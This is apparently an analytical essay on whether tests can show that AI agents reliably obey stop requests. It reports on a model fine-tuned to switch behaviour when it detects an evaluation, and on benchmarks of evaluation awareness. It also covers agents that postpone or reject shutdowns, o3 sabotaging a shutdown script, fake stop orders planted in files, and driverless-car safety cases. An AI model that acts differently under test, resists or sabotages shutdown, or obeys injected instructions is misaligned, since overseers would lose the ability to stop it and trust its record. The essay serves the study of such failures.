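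The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, because two agents that agree in every test will produce the same test results. This would be true even if neither agent could recognise a test, as with the two copies of the toy agent that differed only when no supervisor was logged in. Recognition matters because it lets an agent behave differently only outside the tests. If an agent fails in scattered situations, testers who sample widely will eventually find some of them, but an agent that behaves well only when it sees signs of testing can pass all 3,000 tests and still fail routinely in use.

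Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that had to cross a lava field by a bridge. The bridge always had blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always took the safe path, while another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed in 0.009% and the other in 0.008%, a difference well within chance. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Testers could have exposed the second agent by removing some guardrails, but they would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

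He also derives a limit on how much such an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose the two are equally common, and let *I* be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. *I* ranges from 0, when the observations give no indication, to about 0.69, when they make it certain. The probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, so an *I* of 0.02 allows a difference of 20 percentage points. To guarantee that the agent's rate of obeying stop requests differs by no more than one point, testers would have to keep *I* at 0.00005 or less, which requires tests that are almost indistinguishable from real use.

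### A model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to behave differently when its input contains a sign of testing. The model was trained to output a label meaning "refuse" if the opening instructions described an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" if they described deployment. The labels replaced full answers, so the model never had to produce harmful text.

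On prompts it had not seen in training, the model chose the right label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation wording would have seen a model that always refuses. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy in a modern language model. But Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, so the experiment is not evidence of how often it happens unintentionally.

Santos-Grueiro also paraphrased the opening instructions, keeping their meaning, in 2,880 trials, and the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of them. He interprets the drop of 84 points as a measure of how uncertain testers should be about which policy the model is following. A simpler explanation seems to be that the switch depended on the exact wording, and that without it the model mostly stopped following the format. In two thirds of the trials the model gave no valid label, and 959 of the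 960 valid labels were refusals, whichever setting the instructions described. Testers who had varied their instructions would have noticed that something was odd, though they would not necessarily have known what it was.

### How well models recognise tests

A switch that responds to more general signs would be harder to notice, and it requires a model that can recognise tests in general. Researchers often call this ability evaluation awareness, although a model can recognise a test without acting on it.

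*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the user seemed to have a real need. A record's score was the share of answers pointing to an evaluation. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

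The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family had the highest score. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

An AUROC of 0.89 implies that, at some cut-off, the model flags evaluation records at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher than records of real use. If the model acted on this classification, its behaviour could differ between the two by as much. Even an AUROC of 0.76 implies a difference in flagging rates of at least 30 points.

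The mix of records may explain part of the score. About three quarters of the evaluation records were chats, compared with 56% of those from real use, so a model that classified every chat as an evaluation and everything else as real would score about 0.60. Some models also scored up to 0.08 lower when all models were given the same fixed set of questions than when the questions were selected for them. Li and colleagues also found that every judge model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

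Asking a model whether it is being tested is meant to give an upper limit on how well it recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers have also looked for models that mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

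Silence is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, using a simple classifier to read their internal activity. In each model, the classifier distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. When the models answered 1,000 of the test questions three times each, at most 6.1% of any model's answers contained even a weak hint that it suspected a test. The classifier's score for a question was also almost useless for predicting whether the model would voice suspicion. (The classifier may partly be detecting style, because real chats and test questions differ in many ways.)

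A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested can be enough to undermine the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

These measurements make Santos-Grueiro's second assumption plausible for current models, because an agent has to recognise tests before it can treat them differently. Shutdown experiments are still needed to find out whether models obey fewer stop requests when they see no signs of a test.

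### Running the same moment twice

An operator can often run an agent twice from the same point, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers that the software uses to choose words. An operator who has saved all three can run the model again with only one phrase of the input changed.

Rerunning software is the best reply to the argument from the causal hierarchy. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the standard way to calculate a counterfactual, which has three steps. *Abduction* works out the background factors in the actual case, *action* changes the variable of interest, and *prediction* calculates the result. Abduction is usually the obstacle with people, but a software operator can look up the background factors in a log. In the coin example, she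 could tell the steady agent from the switching agent with one rerun, by restoring the coin's original result and changing the request from blunt to polite.

The reply doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. According to the handout *3 layer causal hierarchy*, computing a counterfactual requires a functional model of the system, or at least some properties of one. An operator who can rerun the agent has the system itself, which is better than a model. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a related case, in which several causal models fit the same history but predict different results from an intervention. It calculates how far one has to go beyond the history to tell them apart.

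However, a single rerun can reveal less about an agent's disposition than it seems to. Suppose that a language model gives "stop" a probability of one half after either wording, and the software around it chooses a response by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If the software chooses "stop" whenever the number is below 0.5, the result is the steady agent. If it uses that rule for blunt requests but chooses "stop" above 0.5 for polite ones, the result is the switching agent. The neural network and its probabilities are the same in both cases. Whether a different wording would have worked this time then depends on a detail of the sampling code, which hardly anyone would count as part of the agent's disposition.

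Checking whether the probabilities change is more informative. If "stop" has a probability of 0.99 after a blunt request and 0.02 after a polite one, the wording changes the outcome at least 97% of the time, whatever the sampling code does. For an agent that takes many steps, the operator can estimate these probabilities by running each version many times with fresh random numbers.

Reruns also make it harder for an agent to recognise a test. An operator can save the state of a real session, insert a stop request and let a copy of the agent continue from there. Up to that point the copy's input is word for word what the original agent received, so nothing in it marks the situation as a test. If the rest of the run also contained no such sign, *I* would be 0, and by Santos-Grueiro's limit the copy would act as the original would have. In practice the request may look out of place, and the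 copied tools and mail server have to respond as the real ones would.

The method works less well before a model's release, when the model has not yet had conversations with users. Developers can instead take conversations that users had with other models and let the new model write the final replies. Li and colleagues tested whether this removes traces of the original model. Even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages, the identity of the original model still explained a similar share, between 8% and 11%, of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. A new model continuing such a conversation may therefore notice that another model wrote the beginning.

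### What reruns leave open

Each rerun tests one change at one moment. If Yue had tried the agent on a copy of her full inbox, she would probably have discovered the problem, but she would not have learned how the agent would handle next year's inbox or a different mail program. Marzieh Zare, in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, wants evidence that an agent's dispositions stay stable under disturbances, new kinds of input and changing incentives. Reruns can provide it, but only for the changes that someone thinks to try.

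People can't be reset either. Suppose that an experiment assigned frank and flattering progress reports to supervisors at random and produced the figures from the earlier example, a 0.3 chance of a stop after a frank report and 0.1 after a flattering one. The flattering report then prevents a stop on at least 20% of occasions, the difference between the two rates. The figure could be as high as 30% if some supervisors would stop the agent only after the flattering report, and the experiment can't determine where in this range it lies. The range is narrow enough to justify condemning the flattering report, but if both rates were 0.3, it would run from 0 to 30%. The experiment then couldn't distinguish an agent whose flattery prevents no stops from one whose flattery prevents a stop on 30% of occasions.

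Finally, conduct doesn't determine motives, even if the operator knows the agent's entire policy. Suppose the toy agent stops in every row with a request. Any of three explanations would fit its table. The agent may want to obey and be good at choosing actions. It may want to keep running but choose so badly that it always picks the worst action for that goal. Or it may have no goals and simply follow a rule.

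*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour is not a reliable way to identify what it wants. The explanation that the agent wants something and chooses well is about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite and chooses badly. Observers therefore need some assumption about how competent the agent is, and its behaviour doesn't supply one.

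While an agent and its situations stay the same, an operator can ignore which disposition produces its conduct. The disposition matters when the agent improves. An agent that obeys because it wants to would still obey if it got better at planning, whereas one that obeys by mistake would stop. Researchers can look for this difference in a model's internal activity, but not in a record of its conduct alone.

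An agent's beliefs about its environment are easier to recover from its behaviour than its dispositions are. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which others can extract from its choices. For example, someone could offer the agent two goals, one met if a stop message arrives on time in at most seven of ten attempts and the other met if it arrives on time in more than seven. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to be met. By varying the threshold, the questioner can estimate how reliable the agent expects the message to be. This could reveal that an agent knows its own traffic delays stop messages, but not whether it would use that knowledge to avoid being stopped. The method also assumes that the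 agent sincerely pursues whatever goal people give it, which is part of what a sceptic doubts.

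## The view that scenario testing can suffice, as with automated vehicles

Regulators allow driverless taxis to carry passengers through combinations of street, weather and traffic that no tester tried. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, private fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 such cars in 2025. Nobody has proved their driving software safe. Developers instead rely on tests in well-chosen situations, records from the road, and a written argument that connects the two.

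Some people think operators could come to trust AI agents in the same way. They can accept that a record of behaviour fits many dispositions, because they think an operator doesn't need to know which one her agent has, as long as she can show that it rarely fails where she uses it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with unknown probability *d* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is $(1-d)^n$. After *n* passes, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of *d* that would make such a streak less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

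$$(1-d)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-d) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *d*, ln(1 − *d*) is very close to −*d*, which gives

$$d \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So 300 clean trials show a failure rate below about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion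 miles, or about 400 years.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several mileage estimates, including RAND's, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection applies to the larger figures for comparing fleets, but not to the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above.

Shutdown tests are much cheaper to run than road miles, but they are often not independent. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 evaluations over 150 tasks, 9,000 for each of seven models. If a model had stopped in all 9,000 of its runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 3,000 on its failure rate. But if the task alone determined whether the model stopped, those runs would amount to only 150 trials, and the bound would be 2%.

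### Staging the encounters that matter

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and need other methods. The main one is to stage dangerous encounters rather than wait for them to happen.

Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van once in ten million miles, and that the car would hit the child one time in ten. The car would then hit a child once per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of deaths in human driving. Testers would have to drive about 300 million miles to meet 30 of these encounters, but they can stage 30 on a track with a dummy in a few days. If the car passes them all, its failure rate per encounter is below 10% with 95% confidence, so the 30 tests give as much evidence about these encounters as 300 million miles of driving. This holds only if the testers are right about how often children run out and the dummy is enough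 like a child.

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "the car meets an oncoming school bus that is loading children". A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and their ranges: the car's speed, its distance from the bus when the red lights start flashing, how long the bus stands, the number of lanes between them, and the height of the sun. A *concrete scenario* picks one value for each parameter, so that a simulator or a test driver can run it. Ten values for each of the five parameters give 100,000 concrete scenarios. If each takes a minute to simulate, one computer can run them all in 69 days, and a thousand computers can do so in under two hours. Testers can then examine more closely the combinations in which the car only just stopped.

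Scenario databases collect these descriptions from accident reports, recorded traffic and expert judgement. Testers measure *coverage*, the share of the listed scenarios and parameter ranges that they have run. Full coverage of the five parameters above provides evidence only about those five. If nobody thought to include other cars driving past the bus, the automated car could fail whenever that happens and still pass every test.

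Testers also have to specify the conditions in which the system will operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU authorities can approve fully automated vehicles, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for, such as an area, a time of day, or certain kinds of road and weather. It divides scenarios into *nominal* ones, which are foreseeable and uneventful; *critical* ones, such as an unexpected event or a low sun that blinds the cameras; and *failure* ones, in which a component breaks. The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain.

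For Yue's email agent, a domain might be "mailboxes with fewer than 1,000 messages". Her trial on a toy inbox would have been relevant evidence within that domain, and the software could have refused to start on her real inbox.

### Situations that nobody has listed

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as software mistaking a white lorry for bright sky. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Developers can remove known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the system or narrowing its domain. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder, because developers have to find them first. Under the standard, developers reduce both kinds of unsafe scenario until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to eliminate either.

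Another standard, ISO 34502, makes the search more systematic by starting from how driving works. A car has to perceive its surroundings, decide what to do in traffic, and control its own motion. Testers can list what might disturb each of these tasks, such as glare or a hidden pedestrian for perception, a car that cuts in for decisions, and a wet bend for control. They can then test whether the car avoids the collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A list built this way can include situations that have never caused a recorded accident.

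Testers can also estimate how much is missing from a list. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have come up exactly once. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good showed that the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 12 in 10,000, the number of types seen once divided by the number of encounters. The car might handle the new type well, so this is an upper estimate of the danger from new types. But the estimate holds only as long as encounters keep arising as they did before, and it depends on how finely people sort them. If every bus stop counted as its own type, almost every encounter would be of a new type.

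### Regulations and safety cases

Each kind of test has a weakness, so regulators combine them. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists the parts of this "multi-pillar" approach, which a UN working group developed: a scenario catalogue, simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, an audit, and monitoring in service. Simulators can run millions of scenarios but may model the performance of a tyre or a camera inaccurately. Track tests can check the simulator on a few of those scenarios. Drives on real roads turn up scenarios that aren't in the catalogue, and monitoring looks for more after the cars go on sale.

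In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor performance on the road, and their vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

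The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. A global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement covers the United States, China and Canada, among others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that it was established on 24 June with no votes against and abstentions from Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. A parallel regulation under a 1958 agreement lets manufacturers sell a car approved in one member country in the others without further checks. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

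Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach in the draft rules as a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it down into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The rules don't set one number that a car has to reach.

The main claim in a safety case for the email agent could be that, in mailboxes under 1,000 messages, at most three in a thousand authorised stop requests fail. This would rest on three narrower claims, that the request reaches the agent's software, that the software recognises it, and that the agent then halts. If each step fails at most once in a thousand requests, at most three requests in a thousand fail overall, even if the failures are correlated. Network logs could support the first claim, tests of many wordings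 could support the second, and a proof about a loop that cuts the model off could support the third.

This way of arguing lets people combine proofs with tests and forces them to write down their assumptions, so a critic can attack a particular step. The weak point is how the main claim is divided into smaller ones. If the agent can delay the mail server and nobody listed that as a way for requests to fail, the main claim can be false even though every smaller claim is well supported.

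### The record of a large operator

The best evidence that scenario testing works comes from what happened to the cars afterwards. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
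|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on the same types of road in the same counties, excluding freeways. It takes the human figures from police reports and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

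Waymo's figures for serious crashes are based on small numbers, about 3 crashes against 58 expected from human drivers. Three events are compatible with a true average of up to about 9, so a cautious reading is that Waymo still has at least 85% fewer serious crashes. Waymo publishes these figures itself, but also publishes the underlying data so that other researchers can check them.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the UN rules call for a comparison with a competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. If it were half the overall rate, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

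Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total mileage also combines many versions of the software, so the 3/*n* rule would apply to their average and not to the version now on the road. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether it is safe enough.

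### Cars that drove past school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and wait until it has finished. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating in October, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the agency of 19 more cases, which cameras on its buses had recorded.

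Waymo found a software fault that made its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district had already complained that five of its cases came after a 5 November letter in which, Government Technology reports, Waymo said updates were in place. In December the company filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles.

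Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. By late January the school district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses (Education Week, 2026).

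In the January case, the car stopped and left the decision to a human assistant, roughly as the off-switch game recommends, but the assistant was wrong. Scenario tests of the driving software alone would not have caught this, because the failure was in the combination of car, question and assistant.

The original fault is a bigger problem for defenders of scenario testing, because it occurred at least 19 times in one school district within a few months and so was not a one-in-a-trillion coincidence. Testers could have missed it by ending each run once the car had stopped, although the law also requires the car to stay stopped. Shutdown tests can have the same flaw, since a test that records only whether an agent halts will pass one that resumes a minute later.

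Crash statistics didn't reveal the problem either, because there were no crashes. In Austin, Waymo's injury rate is 84% below that of human drivers. The first warnings came from the cameras of a television station and a school district. The repair is still hard to assess, because calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many buses the cars met as well as how many they passed illegally. To show that the cars fail at fewer than one bus in a thousand, someone would have to record 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

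Still, oversight did work, though slowly. The fault came to light before it hurt anyone, investigators could demand answers, and Waymo could change every car at once. Defenders of scenario testing can reasonably say that monitoring exists to catch such faults. Their argument holds only if failures are visible and mild enough that people can learn from the first few.

### One bad situation in a trillion

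Some faults are much harder to find. Suppose the toy agent has 40 features, which gives about 1.1 trillion situations, far too many to check one by one, and it ignores a stop request in exactly one of them. A million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of including that situation. If the agent passes them all, the tester can correctly say that its failure rate is below three in a million without having found the fault.

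If situations arise at random, the fault is harmless. An agent that meets a thousand situations a day would take about three million years, on average, to reach the bad one. Three things could change that:

- **An adversary looks for it.** Someone who can read the agent's code may find the situation directly. Someone with a copy to experiment on may also find it if there are partial signs. If the agent hesitates slightly longer for every feature that matches, an attacker can set the features one at a time and needs about 40 attempts.
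- **The agent steers towards it.** Suppose the agent does better by its own score if it keeps running, and it can affect the features, for instance by logging a supervisor out. It may then bring about the one situation in which stop requests don't work.
- **It coincides with high stakes.** The bad situation may be the one in which the agent is halfway through deleting the only copy of a company's records. People are much more likely to send a stop request then than at a random moment.

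Defenders have a good answer for ordinary faults, which usually depend on a few conditions and not on all 40 at once. If the agent fails whenever three particular features have particular values, one random test in eight will expose it. Here is how a million random tests do against faults of different kinds:

| Features that have to coincide | Chance that one test exposes the fault | Chance that a million tests do |
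|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | almost certain |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | almost certain |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 61% |
| 30 | 1 in about 1 billion | 0.09% |
| 40 | 1 in about 1.1 trillion | 0.0001% |

A million tests are more than enough to find faults that depend on only three features, since just 200 random tests will almost certainly include every combination of values for every three features. This is probably why testing works as well as it does in engineering. But relying on testing requires believing that the system's faults are simple in terms of the features that the testers vary. A fault that an attacker planted, or one that depends on an exact sentence in the input, may not be simple in this way.

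### How driving differs from general-purpose agents

People who want to transfer the method to AI agents have one clear advantage, which is that agents are cheap to test. A company with millions of users could quickly collect 300,000 real stop requests, enough to show a failure rate below one in 100,000 if none fail. But police forces and road agencies have counted crashes and miles for decades, while nobody keeps comparable public records of how often people tell agents to stop and what happens next. There is also no human benchmark to compare agents against. A crash leaves a damaged car, but a user may never know that an agent quietly made a stop request less likely. This matters most for conditions 2 and 3, because the failures there are requests that never came or that the agent provoked.

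Physics also helps people who test cars. A pedestrian can't cross a street in a tenth of a second, so testers can set realistic limits for every parameter. And a car that brakes in time at 30 and at 32 miles per hour will usually do so at 31. Text has no such limits or order. Adding "don't" to "delete the drafts" reverses the instruction, and testers can't assume that an agent that handles two messages correctly will also handle one that seems to fall between them.

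Cars also have a fallback that suits most situations. Under the European Commission's regulation, this is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a stop in a safe condition. Where the manufacturer's safety concept provides for it, an operator on board or at a remote desk can request this manoeuvre or deactivate the driving system. That is close to a shutdown request, and testers can try it at different speeds, in heavy traffic and with a broken sensor. But an agent that has moved half of a company's files may leave things worse by stopping at once than by finishing or never starting, so developers would have to define a safe stop for each kind of task.

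The domain also makes a large difference. Waymo chooses the cities and maps the streets before it carries passengers, whereas users of a general-purpose agent choose its tasks and connect it to accounts and tools that its developers have never seen. Scenario testing is much stronger for an agent that only sorts mail in mailboxes of limited size than for one that can do anything a computer can.

Finally, developers of driving software can usually assume that a car drives the same way on a test track as on the road, unless somebody has programmed it not to. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only then. Researchers had already measured far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. A language-model agent could behave differently in tests without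 anyone programming it to, since models can often tell tests from real use and training might teach them to act on the difference. Whether they do so with stop requests should be tested under realistic conditions, as the researchers did by measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road. For agents, reruns of real sessions can serve this purpose.

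## Whether good conduct in tested situations carries over to new ones

Scenario tests and reruns of real sessions help an operator only if her agent treats new situations much as it treated the tested ones. Researchers have begun to measure this for shutdown requests. Some models obeyed them about equally often in every kind of work, but for others, a low refusal rate in one kind of work did not reliably predict the rate in another.

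### The same requests in three kinds of work

Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified contains real software faults for the agent to repair, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs the agent does by typing commands into a terminal, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The six requests included a plain "stop now", an order from a human overseer, a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Each request appeared at ten positions in each task or session, so every model faced 3,000 tests per source.

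The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, reject it, or first use a tool that checked whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Biyani and colleagues counted the agent as refusing if it postponed or rejected the shutdown or tried to continue the task. Refusal rates, in percent, were:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
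| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's rate on SWE-bench runs from 0.6% to 1.2%. Its rate on Terminal-Bench was more than nine times the upper end. The interval is valid for tasks similar to those in SWE-bench, but an operator who relied on it when using Qwen for terminal work would have greatly underestimated the rate.

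Which requests Qwen resisted more often also depended on the benchmark. It refused a plain "stop now" in 0.2% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.5% on Terminal-Bench and 18.2% on SWE-chat. For a notice that a production system was down and needed the agent's resources, the rates were 0.4%, 27.5% and 5.6%, respectively. Testers who looked for Qwen's weak spot only on Terminal-Bench would have picked the outage notice and considered the plain request fairly safe.

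Refusal rates also depended on when the request arrived, but not in a consistent direction. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen refused 21.6% of requests that arrived in the first tenth of a recording and 2.9% of those in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% between the first and last tenths.

Some of these differences may come from the test setup rather than the work. On SWE-bench the request replaced the output that the agent was waiting for, whereas on Terminal-Bench it came at the end of that output. The answer format and scoring rules also differed. On SWE-chat, almost half of the refusals of a plain "stop now", nearly all of them Qwen's, came from agents that agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing. That is a milder fault than defiance, but it still leaves the operator with a running agent. Her own setup will also differ from the testers',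 so she has to consider differences in both the setup and the work.

Software blocked the agents' task commands, so Biyani and colleagues could observe only how an agent reacted to the request, not whether it stayed stopped.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, did not refuse any requests in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would put its refusal rate below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 tasks, and if the task alone determined whether the model refused, the upper bound would be about 5.8%.

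The truth is probably somewhere in between, and other models' results suggest where. The interval for DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench, 1.5% to 6.2%, is about as wide as 240 independent tests would give. Qwen's interval on Terminal-Bench corresponds to about 840. If Fable 5's tests are related to a similar degree, its clean record puts the upper bound on its refusal rate somewhere between 0.4% and 1.3%. The record can't be used to estimate how closely the tests are related, because without any refusals we can't see which tests tend to fail together.

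These bounds apply only to the six request wordings tested. Biyani and colleagues chose those wordings themselves, and they note that their intervals don't include uncertainty from that choice.

Fable 5 never refused to stop in its Terminal-Bench tests, but it registered a stop in 93.9% of them, not all. In the other 6.1%, it neither stopped nor refused, for example because its reply was empty or in a format that the software couldn't read.

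### Without a signature, and with a fake one

Biyani and colleagues ran the same six requests as plain text before they added the signature check. They used one position per task and request, which gave 300 tests for each model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 refused 23.0% of the requests, compared with 0% with the check.

That comparison overstates the change, because in the runs without the check Biyani and colleagues counted every reply that didn't stop as a refusal. Counting all such replies in both versions gives a fairer picture of Terminal-Bench:

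| Model | Did not stop, with check (%) | Did not stop, without check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 |

Six of the seven models still did worse without the check, and Fable 5 failed to stop almost four times as often. DeepSeek did much better without it, possibly because it then had fewer formatting instructions to follow. Fable 5 carried on after 70% of the budget warnings. Grok 4.6 never failed to stop on SWE-bench, with or without the check, but on Terminal-Bench it failed to stop after 34% of the unsigned scheduled shutdowns (17 of 50). Its good conduct carried over when either the task or the authentication changed, but not when both did.

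Some agents refused even after the tool had confirmed the signature, so reasonable distrust of unsigned messages, which anyone might have written, can't explain every refusal. Such cases made up 11.4% of refusals on Terminal-Bench, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 60.8% on SWE-chat. In one, Kimi checked a scheduled shutdown, learned that it was genuine, and postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

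Agents checked the signature on most SWE-chat requests, so most refusals there were bound to follow a check. The 60.8% therefore doesn't mean that checking makes agents more likely to refuse. Qwen refused 5.4% of the requests whose signature it had confirmed and 12.3% of the others. On Terminal-Bench the figures were 1.8% and 28.7%. But because the agents chose when to check, these figures don't show that checking made them more obedient either.

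An agent can also be too willing to stop. Biyani and colleagues planted fake stop orders, attributed to a human overseer, in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. They did this 32 times for each model, without the signature check. Gemini stopped 26 times, Grok 15, GPT-5.6 Sol 12, Fable 5 once and Qwen never. Testing only with genuine unsigned requests would rank Gemini well above Fable 5 and Qwen, and testing only with planted ones would reverse that ranking. Good conduct on one test is thus partly a sign of bad conduct on the other, unless the agent can tell genuine requests from planted ones.

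### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the agent could only respond to a request that had already arrived. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, put the shutdown mechanism where the model could reach it, which also tests condition 2 (not preventing a request). The model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it received a message that the next fetch would shut the computer down. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, for example by changing the shutdown script.

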